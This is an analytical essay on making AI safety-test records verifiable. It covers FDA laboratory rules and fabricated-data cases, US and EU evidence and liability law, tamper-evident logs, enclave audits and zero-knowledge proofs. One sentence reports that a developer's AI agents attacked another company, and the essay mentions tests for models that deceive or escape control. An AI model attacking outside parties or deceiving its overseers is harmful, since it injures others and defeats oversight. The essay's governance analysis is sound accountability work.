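Before a study begins, the laboratory's managers must name a study director, who is responsible for the whole study. The director signs a protocol, a written plan of the study's aims and methods, and the study officially starts on the date of that signature. FDA's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study* then requires staff to record their observations "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", and to date and sign each entry. Any correction must leave the original entry readable.

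A quality assurance unit, whose members may not work on the study, inspects the study as it proceeds. The unit also checks that the final report matches the raw data and signs a statement listing its inspection dates. The study director must send the raw data, specimens and report to an archive that only authorized staff can enter.

The FDA defines raw data as the original records needed to reconstruct and evaluate the report. An outsider should be able to follow the work from these records, as with a financial auditor's working papers, so a table of final scores would not be enough.

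The quality assurance unit must also keep a master schedule of every safety study at the laboratory, listing each study's start date, status and director. If a laboratory runs three studies of a drug and submits only the best one, the schedule should show the other two. But the laboratory writes the schedule itself, so a dishonest laboratory can leave studies out.

| Requirement in Part 58 | What it helps an enforcer prove |
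|---|---|
| Prompt, signed and dated entries | Someone ran the test, and when |
| Identity checks on the product and labels on specimens | The test covered the right version |
| Dated signatures on the protocol and final report | The test finished before the release |
| Protocol approved in advance | The testers used the planned method |
| Master schedule | The laboratory did not hide other tests |
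| Quality assurance, archives and inspection | The other records are genuine |

None of these requirements shows that anyone used the test result in deciding to release the product. The FDA does not need a company's meeting minutes as evidence of this, because the agency makes the decision itself when it reviews the application.

FDA inspectors can examine and copy a laboratory's study records. If the laboratory refuses to let them in, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application, so the agency does not have to prove that nobody ran the test. Inspectors normally cannot demand the quality assurance unit's findings, presumably because the unit's staff might write less candidly if inspectors could read them. Inspectors can see when the unit inspected each study and who did the inspection.

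The FDA has similar leverage over imported drugs. BioSpace's *FDA warns Chinese providers of compounding APIs over record-request refusals* describes two ingredient makers that did not hand over records. Ten weeks after first asking for them, the FDA put both companies on a list that lets border officials detain their products without examining them. One company had said it would stop making the products for the US market, but the FDA replied that the company still had to supply records for goods already sold there.

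### Electronic records and data integrity

When a laboratory keeps its records on a computer instead of on paper with ink and signatures, another FDA regulation, Part 11, applies. Since 1997 it has required "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" for electronic records. The software must log when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry, and must preserve the earlier version. The system must also be able to detect invalid or altered records, according to the official online text at eCFR.

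Buta, writing on the blog of a pharmaceutical engineering society, calls this one of the most under-implemented requirements for such systems. Many companies think logging who changed what and when is enough to comply, and they can overlook the duties to secure the log and preserve the earlier entry.

Regulators want test records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, or "ALCOA" for short. FDA inspectors found failures of all five at two Chinese laboratories that test medical devices for manufacturers, as described in the FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025) and *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024).

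- **Attributable:** Huatongwei reused photocopied pages in nine guinea pig studies. The copies included technicians' signatures, so a signature did not show who had done the work.
- **Legible:** Huatongwei's staff numbered tissue slides in pencil, and some of the numbers had become unreadable.
- **Contemporaneous:** Huatongwei's staff had not archived any study protocols until the FDA announced an inspection. They changed every study folder on the archivist's drive at about the time the inspectors were due.
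- **Original:** A machine at Huatongwei produced the results of fever tests on rabbits, but the laboratory kept only handwritten copies.
- **Accurate:** When Mid-Link's technicians could not get a steady reading from a scale, they took an animal's weight from the day before and added a number. Several animals in the same study therefore appeared to gain exactly 0.5 grams.

An audit trail would have recorded when a Mid-Link technician typed in a weight, but not whether there was an animal on the scale. Connecting the scale directly to the computer would make it harder to invent weights.

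The five words also leave out completeness, which regulators added in a later version of the list. BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins’ selective recording that 'compromises' data* reports that analysts at a Eurofins laboratory in Pennsylvania wrote down some bacterial test results only in certain circumstances. Eurofins interviewed its analysts, reviewed some of the records and concluded that the results were valid. The FDA did not accept this conclusion because the laboratory had no photographs of the test plates and had already admitted that its records were unreliable.

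### How the FDA caught the copied data

In February 2024, the FDA warned device manufacturers that a growing number of outside laboratories were submitting fabricated or copied data, according to RAPS. The FDA has since rejected all data from three of them. Its *Notifications on Data Integrity* names the three as Mid-Link, Huatongwei and SDWH, a testing company at Soochow University. The increase may partly reflect closer checking by the FDA, so it does not show how common fabrication is.

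Inspectors found some of the copying by reading a laboratory's files. In Huatongwei's observation records for one 13-week study, the handwritten slash marks and signatures were identical from week 2 to week 9. The master schedule was missing 14 of the 26 studies that the inspectors asked about.

The FDA found other problems by comparing reports. FDA (2025) told Mid-Link that different groups of guinea pigs, tested on different dates, had identical sets of starting weights. A manufacturer that saw only its own report would have had no reason to be suspicious.

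A rough calculation shows why such a match is strong evidence. Suppose any two guinea pigs have a 1 in 20 chance of the same recorded weight. The chance that two groups of ten match, animal by animal, is

(1/20)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

If the FDA compared 1,000 groups with one another, it would make nearly 500,000 comparisons, and the chance of even one match by luck would still be about 1 in 20 million.

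Huatongwei argued that animals raised in similar conditions may have similar weights, which would make a chance match more likely. If any two animals had a 1 in 5 chance of matching, the FDA would have about a 5 percent chance of finding one identical pair of groups among the 1,000. But similar conditions could not easily explain many matches or identical handwriting.

FDA (2026) concluded that Huatongwei, a testing laboratory, had copied results or "created falsified or otherwise invalid data". In June 2026 the agency rejected all of the laboratory's data until it fixes the problems. The FDA did not have to establish which of the laboratory's many studies had really taken place. The penalty is severe for a business that sells test results, and honest clients may have to pay for their tests again.

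Record-keeping rules did not prevent any of this. Mid-Link and Huatongwei both had study directors and quality assurance units, but the directors did not stop the bad data and the units failed in their duties. Huatongwei admitted that its quality assurance staff were unfamiliar with the rules. The photocopying went on for years, and the FDA took 17 months after its January 2025 inspection to reject everything.

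### The limits of an outside laboratory

IBT, Mid-Link, SDWH and Huatongwei were all third parties. Their clients chose and paid them, as AI developers would choose and pay auditors under the Illinois act. An outside laboratory also has its own reason to cheat, because skipping the work saves it money. A signed statement from an outside tester is therefore weak evidence unless someone else can check the records behind it.

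The same thing has happened with wireless devices, which an accredited laboratory must certify before anyone can sell them in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026) reports that SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, admitted submitting reports with copied data. The Federal Communications Commission found 33 product registrations that apparently relied on identical test reports, some for entirely different products.

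Adding another outside auditor may not solve the problem. When Huatongwei offered to bring in external auditors every quarter, the FDA replied that such audits can help but that the laboratory also needed working internal controls. The FDA also said Huatongwei had not explained what the auditors would check in the planned inspections of its animal work, or why four visits a year would be enough. Some of the documents Huatongwei sent in its defence came from SDWH, whose data the FDA was already rejecting.

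### What AI testing could borrow

Before each round of safety tests, an AI developer could sign and date a protocol that lists the model version, tests, thresholds and the safeguards each result would trigger. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, such a protocol could have shown whether OpenAI had decided before testing that the extra safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

The FDA's definition of raw data would also suit AI tests. An inspector would need the prompts, the model's full answers, the settings, the scoring method and a digital fingerprint of the model to reconstruct a test. A master schedule could list every test run, much like the numbered list suggested earlier for the EU's test file.

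AI tests are easier to check than animal tests because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, and an inspector can repeat the test on it. Suppose a developer reports that a model gave dangerous answers to 2 percent of 1,000 prompts. An inspector could run 100 of those prompts, chosen at random, on the stored copy. If 40 of the answers were dangerous, chance could not plausibly explain the difference, and the developer would have to account for it. A result close to 2 percent would support the reported figure, but it would not show when the original test was done.

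Other checks would work less well on AI tests. A model can give the same answer twice under the same settings, so identical results are less suspicious than they would be for two guinea pigs. A dishonest developer could also have a language model write thousands of varied, plausible transcripts, which would be harder to spot than a photocopied signature.

Inspection is the part of the FDA's system that AI regulation most obviously lacks. No US agency regularly visits AI developers to read their test records. California's Attorney General began demanding OpenAI's records only after the developer's AI agents had attacked another company, and METR's staff work inside Anthropic by invitation.

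### Where the comparison fails

Device laboratories use established tests, such as the guinea pig test for skin allergies, and international standards describe how to run many of them. AI developers have few agreed methods for measuring whether a model would deceive people or escape control. A signed protocol would prove that a developer followed its own plan, but the plan might be poor.

In August the FDA acknowledged in a discussion paper that exhaustive testing may be impractical for medical devices that use generative AI, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). The agency is considering assessing these devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by a trial in realistic conditions. It is also considering accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

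The lack of agreed methods does not excuse invented results, though. Huatongwei partly blamed an international standard for not clearly defining how to score tissue damage. A vague standard might lead two pathologists to give different scores, but it would not explain identical scores across several studies.

AI models also change faster than drugs. A drug company can sell the same compound years after testing it, while an AI developer may update a model every week. If a full round of tests takes three weeks and the developer releases 50 updates a year, fully testing every update would take 150 weeks of testing a year, or about three teams working all the time. A more practical rule would require full tests only after a substantial change, as the EU's code of practice allows. An inspector could then check a sample of the developer's reasons for relying on earlier tests.

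The largest difference is that drug companies need permission to sell their products, while SB 53 does not require approval to release an AI model. When the FDA rejects a laboratory's data, the manufacturer may be unable to market its product. California could reject every test record behind a new model and the developer could still release it. The state would have to go to court and prove a violation. Good records would help the state do so, but a developer with bad records would not automatically lose anything.

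### The cost of keeping records

Laboratories have to pay for archives, quality assurance staff and time spent on paperwork, and some of this spending may do little for safety. The FDA accepted part of this objection. FDA (1984) proposed loosening Part 58 to "reduce the burden of compliance", five years after the rules took effect. FDA (1987) then changed the requirements for quality assurance, protocols, the analysis of test substances and the storage of samples, and said the changes would not compromise the integrity of safety data.

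This history suggests the first version of the rules required too much, but the FDA kept the protocol, the study director, the signed entries and the separate quality assurance unit. The FDA says unreliable data has left it unable to authorize some devices, which can delay patients' access to new products and disrupt supplies.

For a large AI developer, the main cost would probably be delay. The developer in the earlier example gained $30 million by launching a month early, or about $1 million a day. If laboratory-style records cost it $500,000 in staff and storage and delayed the launch by two days, the total would be $2.5 million, $2 million of it from the delay. Most AI tests already run on computers, so software could write the raw records during the test. People would still have to approve the protocol and check the final report, but they could approve the protocol before testing began.

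## What courts infer when required records are missing

The FDA can simply reject a laboratory's data, but an AI regulator usually has to persuade a court that a developer broke the law, and the test records it needs may not exist. Courts have faced this problem with other businesses, and they sometimes count a missing record against the company that should have kept it.

### The pottery workers' unrecorded minutes

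In the 1940s the Mt. Clemens Pottery Company, which employed about 1,200 people at its Michigan plant, rounded their time cards to the quarter hour in its own favor. A worker could be on the clock for 56 minutes a day without pay. Seven workers and their union sued for overtime under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage and hour law. The workers had spent some of the unpaid time walking to their benches, putting on aprons and preparing equipment. The act required the company to keep proper records of working hours, but nobody had recorded how long these tasks took.

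The official who heard the evidence awarded nothing for the preparation, because the workers could not reliably show how much time it had taken. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson et al. v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1946), Justice Murphy rejected that standard of proof and replaced it with two steps:

1. The worker must prove that he did work for which he was not properly paid, and must produce enough evidence to support a "just and reasonable inference" about how much.
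2. The employer must then produce evidence of the precise amount, or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award damages that are only approximate.

Murphy reasoned that a stricter standard would reward employers for failing to keep the records the law required. An employer could not complain that the damages were imprecise when it had failed to keep the records that would have made them precise. This applied even to an employer that had honestly believed the minutes were not work, since it had still benefited from them.

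But the Court relaxed the required proof only for the amount owed. The workers still had to prove that they had done unpaid work. They proved this for the walking and preparation, but their claim that production had started before the scheduled hour failed because the evidence was against it. The Court sent the case back for findings on how long the walking and preparation took, and allowed the lower court to ignore trivial amounts of time. Congress soon limited employers' duty to pay for such time, but courts still use the two steps.

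The *Mt. Clemens* rule is harder to apply to a skipped test, because the dispute is usually over whether there was a violation at all. The rule would help more if investigators had emails proving that a developer skipped some of the ten tests it had promised but could not tell how many. A court could then estimate the number from computing invoices and put the burden on the developer to prove that it skipped fewer.

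### Averages in place of records

Seventy years later the Supreme Court let workers extend this inference. Tyson Foods had not recorded how long employees at a pork plant spent putting on and taking off protective gear. It had at times paid them for a flat four minutes, according to Midpage's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*. The trial court allowed about 3,344 workers to sue as a class. They relied on "representative evidence", estimating each person's time from a sample.

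The Court ruled six to two for the workers in March 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*. Evidence such as the averages could fill the gap left by the employer's poor records if a worker could have used it to prove liability in his own case, according to JD Supra. A worker was owed overtime only if the extra minutes took his week past 40 hours, so the averages helped to show whether Tyson had broken the law as well as how much it owed.

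The decision has limits. Mollen and Handon (2016), in *Statistical Sampling Evidence Might, or Might Not, Be Admissible in Class Actions*, stress that admissibility depends on the purpose of the sample and on what the particular law requires a plaintiff to prove. An average is informative about people who put on similar gear every day, but it would be much less informative about AI releases, because a developer decides separately whether to test each one. If a developer skipped the tests for three of its last five models, that would be a good reason to investigate the sixth but poor proof that the developer skipped the sixth model's tests too.

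### When a gap in the records is evidence

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof that it is true. A tester's note that "the model passed" would be hearsay if the developer used it to prove that the model passed. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event, and the business must have made and kept such records as a regular practice. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that it is untrustworthy.

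The legal guide *Business Records* explains that the drafters thought such records reliable because businesses check them systematically, depend on them, and develop habits of precision by keeping them. A test report that a developer openly wrote for a lawsuit three years after the test would not qualify, though a backdated report might be accepted if nobody noticed the false date.

Rule 803(7) covers the opposite case, in which a party uses the absence of a record to prove that something did not happen. *Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car. The prosecutor can show that no customer had rented the car by having a witness testify that the company's computer had no record of a rental. The rule's drafters called a record's failure to mention something "satisfactory evidence" that it did not exist, but a judge or jury still decides how much the absence proves.

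The party relying on a gap in the records probably has to show that the business would regularly have recorded the missing fact, according to a teaching page from Indiana University. Under North Carolina's version of the rule, quoted in the UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]*, the test is whether the business regularly "made and preserved" such records. If a developer has a dated entry for each of its last 40 tests but none for the loss-of-control test on its newest model, the gap is strong evidence that the test was not run. The gap would prove almost nothing if the developer deleted all results after six months.

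When no law requires test records, this puts a careful developer that forgets one entry in a worse position than a developer that never keeps records. An enforcer can use the missing entry as good evidence against the careful developer, but has no gap to point to when there are no records at all.

A missing public record is easier to use. Under Rule 803(10), an official can certify that a diligent search found no filing. If developers had to deposit test records with an agency, as in the earlier example, the certificate could prove that a developer had not done so. A prosecutor who intends to use a certificate in a criminal case must give notice at least 14 days before trial, and the defendant normally has seven days to object. The Evidence Rules Advisory Committee proposed amending the rule after the Supreme Court held in 2009 that defendants have a constitutional right to confront the analysts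 behind forensic certificates.

An amendment adopted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), in force since December 1, lets federal courts use a witness's earlier remark as evidence of what happened if it contradicts the witness's testimony. Suppose a former tester tells a journalist that nobody ran a test, then testifies that somebody did. The court can now treat the first remark as evidence that nobody ran the test. Before the amendment, it could normally use the remark only to judge whether the tester was believable, unless the tester had made it under oath.

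### Destroyed records

Federal courts can punish a party that destroys electronic evidence, but only under narrow conditions. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, applies when a party should have preserved the information for a current or expected lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information cannot be restored or replaced.

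If the loss harms the other side, the court may do only what is necessary to repair the harm. The court must find that the party that lost the information meant to deprive its opponent of it before presuming that the information was unfavorable, telling the jury to presume so, or deciding the whole case against that party. National Law Review's *Rule 37 in Action* (2025) describes a case that ended in dismissal.

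Before 2015, many courts imposed severe sanctions for negligence, according to National Law Review. Allman (2024) describes the present standard as "specific intent". The change protects companies that lose files by accident, but it also requires an enforcer to prove what someone intended when they deleted files.

Rule 37(e) would rarely help with a skipped test, because it covers only lost information that a party should have kept for litigation. It doesn't apply to records that were never made. It also might not apply to a developer that routinely deletes test results after six months, since the developer may do so long before it expects a lawsuit. Even breaking a law that required developers to keep the results might not trigger sanctions under the rule.

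### Europe's presumption of a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, includes a presumption in the law on defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, including software and AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

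A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The European Union adds in its explanatory recitals that the manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting the evidence it has.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A product that lacks a legally required function for logging its operation counts as violating such a requirement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect is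 likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover its losses from a hack. Discrimination alone does not qualify, which rules out most complaints about hiring software. No one can use the directive against a developer that skipped a test if the model caused none of the harms it covers.

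### The withdrawn presumption of non-compliance

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause damage. If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

This was closer to what a testing rule needs because it concerned the developer's conduct. The Product Liability Directive concerns the product, so a developer can test thoroughly and still be liable for a defect it missed. The proposal would also have let people request evidence about a high-risk system before suing, if the company had already refused to provide it. A second presumption would have linked the defendant's fault to what the AI system did, but only if the link was reasonably likely. The Commission specified that failing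 to file documents with an authority would not be enough to meet that condition.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission saw no prospect of agreement among the EU institutions and said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach.

### A developer with no test report

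Suppose that in October 2028 a company starts selling an app that advises people with diabetes on their insulin dose. EU law requires the company to have a signed, dated test report before selling it. In 2030 the app recommends too much insulin and a patient ends up in hospital. The patient sues, shows the court the app's advice and the medical records, and asks for the report, but the company says it has none.

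The patient would argue that the company has failed to disclose evidence, so the court must presume a defect. The company would point out that it cannot hand over a report that does not exist, and that the Product Liability Directive covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The company's argument is reasonable on the wording, but accepting it would leave a developer with no report better off than one that refused to hand over a bad report.

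The patient could then argue that selling the app without the report broke a mandatory safety requirement. The court would have to decide whether the duty to have a test report is meant to prevent injuries like this one or is only a documentation rule. The patient could also rely on the app's complexity and show that a defect was likely. If the court presumed a defect, the company could test a stored copy of the app to try to show that the app's advice had been sound. The court could award the patient compensation without deciding whether the company had skipped the test.

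The withdrawn proposal had the same weakness because it covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The table compares the two directives with the American rule on lost evidence.

| What happened to the test report | US Rule 37(e) | Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has it but defies an order to disclose it | Does not apply, because the report is not lost | The court presumes a defect | The court would have presumed a breach of duty |
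| The company deleted it to keep it out of a lawsuit | The court may presume that it was unfavorable | Unclear | Presumed breach if a court had ordered the company to preserve it |
| The company deleted it routinely, before any dispute | No sanction | No clear presumption | No clear presumption |
| Nobody ever wrote it | No sanction | No clear presumption | No clear presumption |

### Why the duty to keep records must come first

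A legislature could close the gap in the last two rows with a rule modelled on *Mt. Clemens*. The rule would require developers to keep a dated report of each required test for a fixed period. If a developer could not produce a report, a court would presume the developer had not run the test. The developer could rebut this with other evidence, such as computing logs or messages between testers. The rule would go further than *Mt. Clemens* because the court would presume the violation itself.

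Such a rule would make records valuable even to a developer that always runs its tests. Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance of an investigation, and without a report it would fail to rebut the presumption eight times out of ten. With the $150 million penalty from the earlier example, its expected loss would be

0.10 × 0.80 × $150 million = $12 million.

Laboratory-style records cost $2.5 million in the earlier estimate, so the developer would save money by keeping them.

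The presumption would be unfair without a prior duty to keep records, because a developer could not know which records it would need years later. It would also often be wrong. In the first section's example, where only 60 percent of genuine tests left a record, a court that presumed that a test was skipped whenever its record was missing would be wrong about 62 percent of the time. If a legal duty raised the share of genuine tests that left a record to 99 percent, the error rate would fall to about 4 percent.

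European law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep test reports for ten years. California's SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, and the bill that had one, SB 1047, never became law. A legislature creating such a duty would also have to make clear that a developer breaches it every day the record is missing. Otherwise, an enforcer could miss the deadline for bringing a case, as the government did in Volks Constructors.

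### Whether a missing record can justify a fine

The objections are most serious when a court uses the presumption to impose a fine. In *Mt. Clemens*, the workers were asking to be paid for work that had already benefited their employer. A fine is a punishment, and a developer that ran the test but lost the report has not done what it is being punished for. Even with an error rate of 4 percent, about one in 25 developers fined on the presumption alone would have run the test. Many people would accept that risk in a dispute over compensation but not in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Commission's withdrawn proposal expressly excluded criminal liability.

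Defenders of the presumption can reply that the developer knows about the duty in advance, controls the records, and can rebut it with any other evidence that it ran the test. This is a good answer for a large company two years after a release, but a weaker one for a small company after nine years, when the testers may have left and the computing provider may have deleted its own logs.

A legislature could fine the developer for the missing record itself, so that no one has to guess whether the test was done. But if the fine is $5 million, a developer that gained $30 million by skipping the test will readily admit to bad record-keeping. With a fine of $150 million, a developer that only lost a file would pay as much as one that skipped the test.

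A fairer approach would let the presumption support orders but not, by itself, a large fine. A court could order the developer to stop offering the model until it has run the missing test and filed the report. This would take an honest developer some time and money, but would remove much of the benefit of skipping the test. To obtain a large fine, the enforcer would need further evidence, such as a launch date that left no time for the test or the lack of any computing bill for it.

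Any of these rules would also give a developer that skipped the test a stronger reason to forge the report. Some developers will do so if a model can be taken off the market for a missing report and a false one is unlikely to be detected.

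## Tamper-evident logs and tests run in protected hardware

Cryptography can make a backdated test report easy to expose, but it does not stop a developer from inventing a report before the release, or from running a test ten times and keeping only the best result. Protected chips and mathematical proofs can rule out invented results, but dealing with unreported runs requires a different method.

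### Hashes, chains and timestamps

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret file today and show the file years later, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file has not changed.

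A hash hides a file's contents only if outsiders cannot guess them. If the file contains just "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

In a hash chain, each entry in a list includes the hash of the entry before it:

h₁ = H(h₀, entry 1), h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2), and so on,

where H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose someone edits entry 200 in a log of 500 entries. The hash of entry 200 changes, so it no longer matches the one stored in entry 201, and an auditor who recalculates the chain finds the break.

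But whoever controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 200 onwards and present an unbroken chain. They can also delete the last few entries, because no later entry refers to them. An outsider can catch either change by keeping a copy of the latest hash.

A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. The developer sends a hash of the file to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never receives the file itself. Outsiders have to trust the service to keep an accurate clock and protect its signing key.

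Anyone can read a public append-only log, and its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones unnoticed. Software developers already use one to record signatures on their programs, as Kainan and Hershman describe. With private timestamps, a developer could timestamp two reports, one with a pass and one with a fail, and later show only the convenient one. A public log prevents this because both entries would appear under the developer's name.

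### What a timestamped test record proves

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 1, 2028. On May 20 the developer hashes the model's weights, the test set and the results, puts the three hashes in one record, and has the record timestamped. In 2031 an investigator obtains the files and confirms that all three hashes match those in the record. The table compares this evidence with the five facts an enforcer needs.

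| Fact | What the record establishes |
|---|---|
| Someone ran a test | Only that a file of results existed, which the developer could have invented |
| The test ran on the released version | Which weights the developer named, but not that they produced the results or that customers received them |
| The test finished before the release | Yes, if the results are genuine |
| The testers used the prescribed method | Which questions they had, but not the settings, scoring or number of attempts |
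| The result entered the release decision | Nothing |

The developer could strengthen the record by also hashing the settings and scoring software, and by including the hash of the results in the signed release approval. Nobody can know that hash before the results exist, so the approval must have been signed after them. The signer might still not have read the results.

The record is most useful against backdating. The vendor in the European example, who wrote a report in 2031 and dated it December 2027, would have no timestamp from 2027.

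Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves mathematically that one record cannot stand for two different events, nobody without the signing key can forge a record, and two different lists cannot end in the same hash, as long as nobody breaks the hash function or the signature scheme. Kao also considers attackers who try to suppress evidence, but none of these guarantees ensures that every event has a record.

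### A log of the whole release process

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log that covers a model from its training data to incidents after release. Software adds technical entries automatically, such as test scores, saved versions and changes to the settings that customers use. People add approvals, waivers and formal statements, along with their reasons and any conditions.

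The entries made by people help show the last of the five facts, whether the decision took the test result into account. An approval can name the model version and cite the test results, and its place in the chain shows whether it came before the launch. A waiver could serve as the written exemption suggested earlier for releases like GPT-4 Turbo.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. A developer can attach it to Hugging Face's training software with a few lines of code, and it writes an entry whenever that software starts training, evaluates the model or saves a version. Another part logs hashes of users' requests and the model's replies. Managers can record approvals without changing the model's code, and an auditor can run a function that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

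The paper does not measure how well any of this works. It gives two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, and describes which log entries investigators could look up in each. It calls the overhead modest but reports no timings, and it suggests field experiments to test whether such logs change how developers behave.

The Python version also keeps the log in an ordinary file without signatures. As with most hash chains that their owners control, a company could edit an old test score, recalculate the later hashes and pass the check. The full design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, which would prevent this.

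Ojewale and colleagues describe even a verified timeline as complete only "relative to the stored log". An engineer who runs a test with a separate program leaves no entry in the log and no gap in the chain that would reveal the test.

### Tests inside protected hardware

Protected hardware can confirm that a computer ran a test. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also hashes the software inside the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Outsiders can check this signed statement, called an attestation, to see exactly which software is running.

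Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests in an enclave:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test software and questions.
2. An enclave starts, and the developer and auditor check its attestation.
3. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted so that neither side sees the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, software and questions to the result.
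5. The enclave publishes that statement in a public log.
6. Customers later use the model in another enclave, which refuses to run it if its hash differs from the tested one.

Running a test in protected hardware establishes that it ran, on which weights and by what method, without anyone having to trust the developer. A public tamper-evident log establishes the date, but an executive could still ignore the result.

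The researchers tried the design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. They had to compress the model because the Amazon enclaves they used had limited memory and no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version on a GPU. An enclave can attest that the compressed model was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike, so a developer that tests a compressed model should release that same version.

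The enclave was also slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost increase of only 21.7 times, but that figure matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

Most of that slowdown came from running without a GPU, and newer GPUs have built-in enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts their slowdown at under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that GPU enclaves could not yet handle work spread across several chips, which the largest models require. By August, NVIDIA's protection also covered the links between GPUs in one system, according to *Benchmarking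 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

### A private test of a Google model

In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues described the first enclave test to combine a leading developer's secret model with another organization's secret questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The questions, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, judged the answers.

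Both sides had to approve the software before it could run in the enclave, which is awkward when each side's software contains trade secrets. The design therefore lets a developer black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

Google's model did not fit this scheme. It relied on Google's own software, which the team could not fully replace with open components, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

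An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not conspire against the user. Here Google was the cloud provider, the model's owner and the employer of many of the researchers, so AVERI had to trust Google more than an ideal design would require. The researchers want to fix these problems in later work. They found that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles to such tests than computing costs.

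Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, for example by giving a chip false information about where its data is stored in memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from different makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this gives thieves more targets, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak the model or the test questions.

### Mathematical proofs of a model's answers

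Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chipmaker. They let a developer prove that a model whose weights have a certain hash gives a certain answer to a certain question, without revealing the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to model testing in four steps:

1. The developer translates the model's calculations into a set of equations, which yields one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
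2. It runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way and saves the answers.
3. It produces a proof for each answer and publishes the proofs together with the hash of the weights.
4. Later, a user who doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that the same model produced it.

They tried this on models ranging from simple regressions to a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters. For the language model, a proof covering a single token took under three seconds to check but 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to make. A 50-token answer would have needed nearly 39 hours of computing, although several computers could have shared the work.

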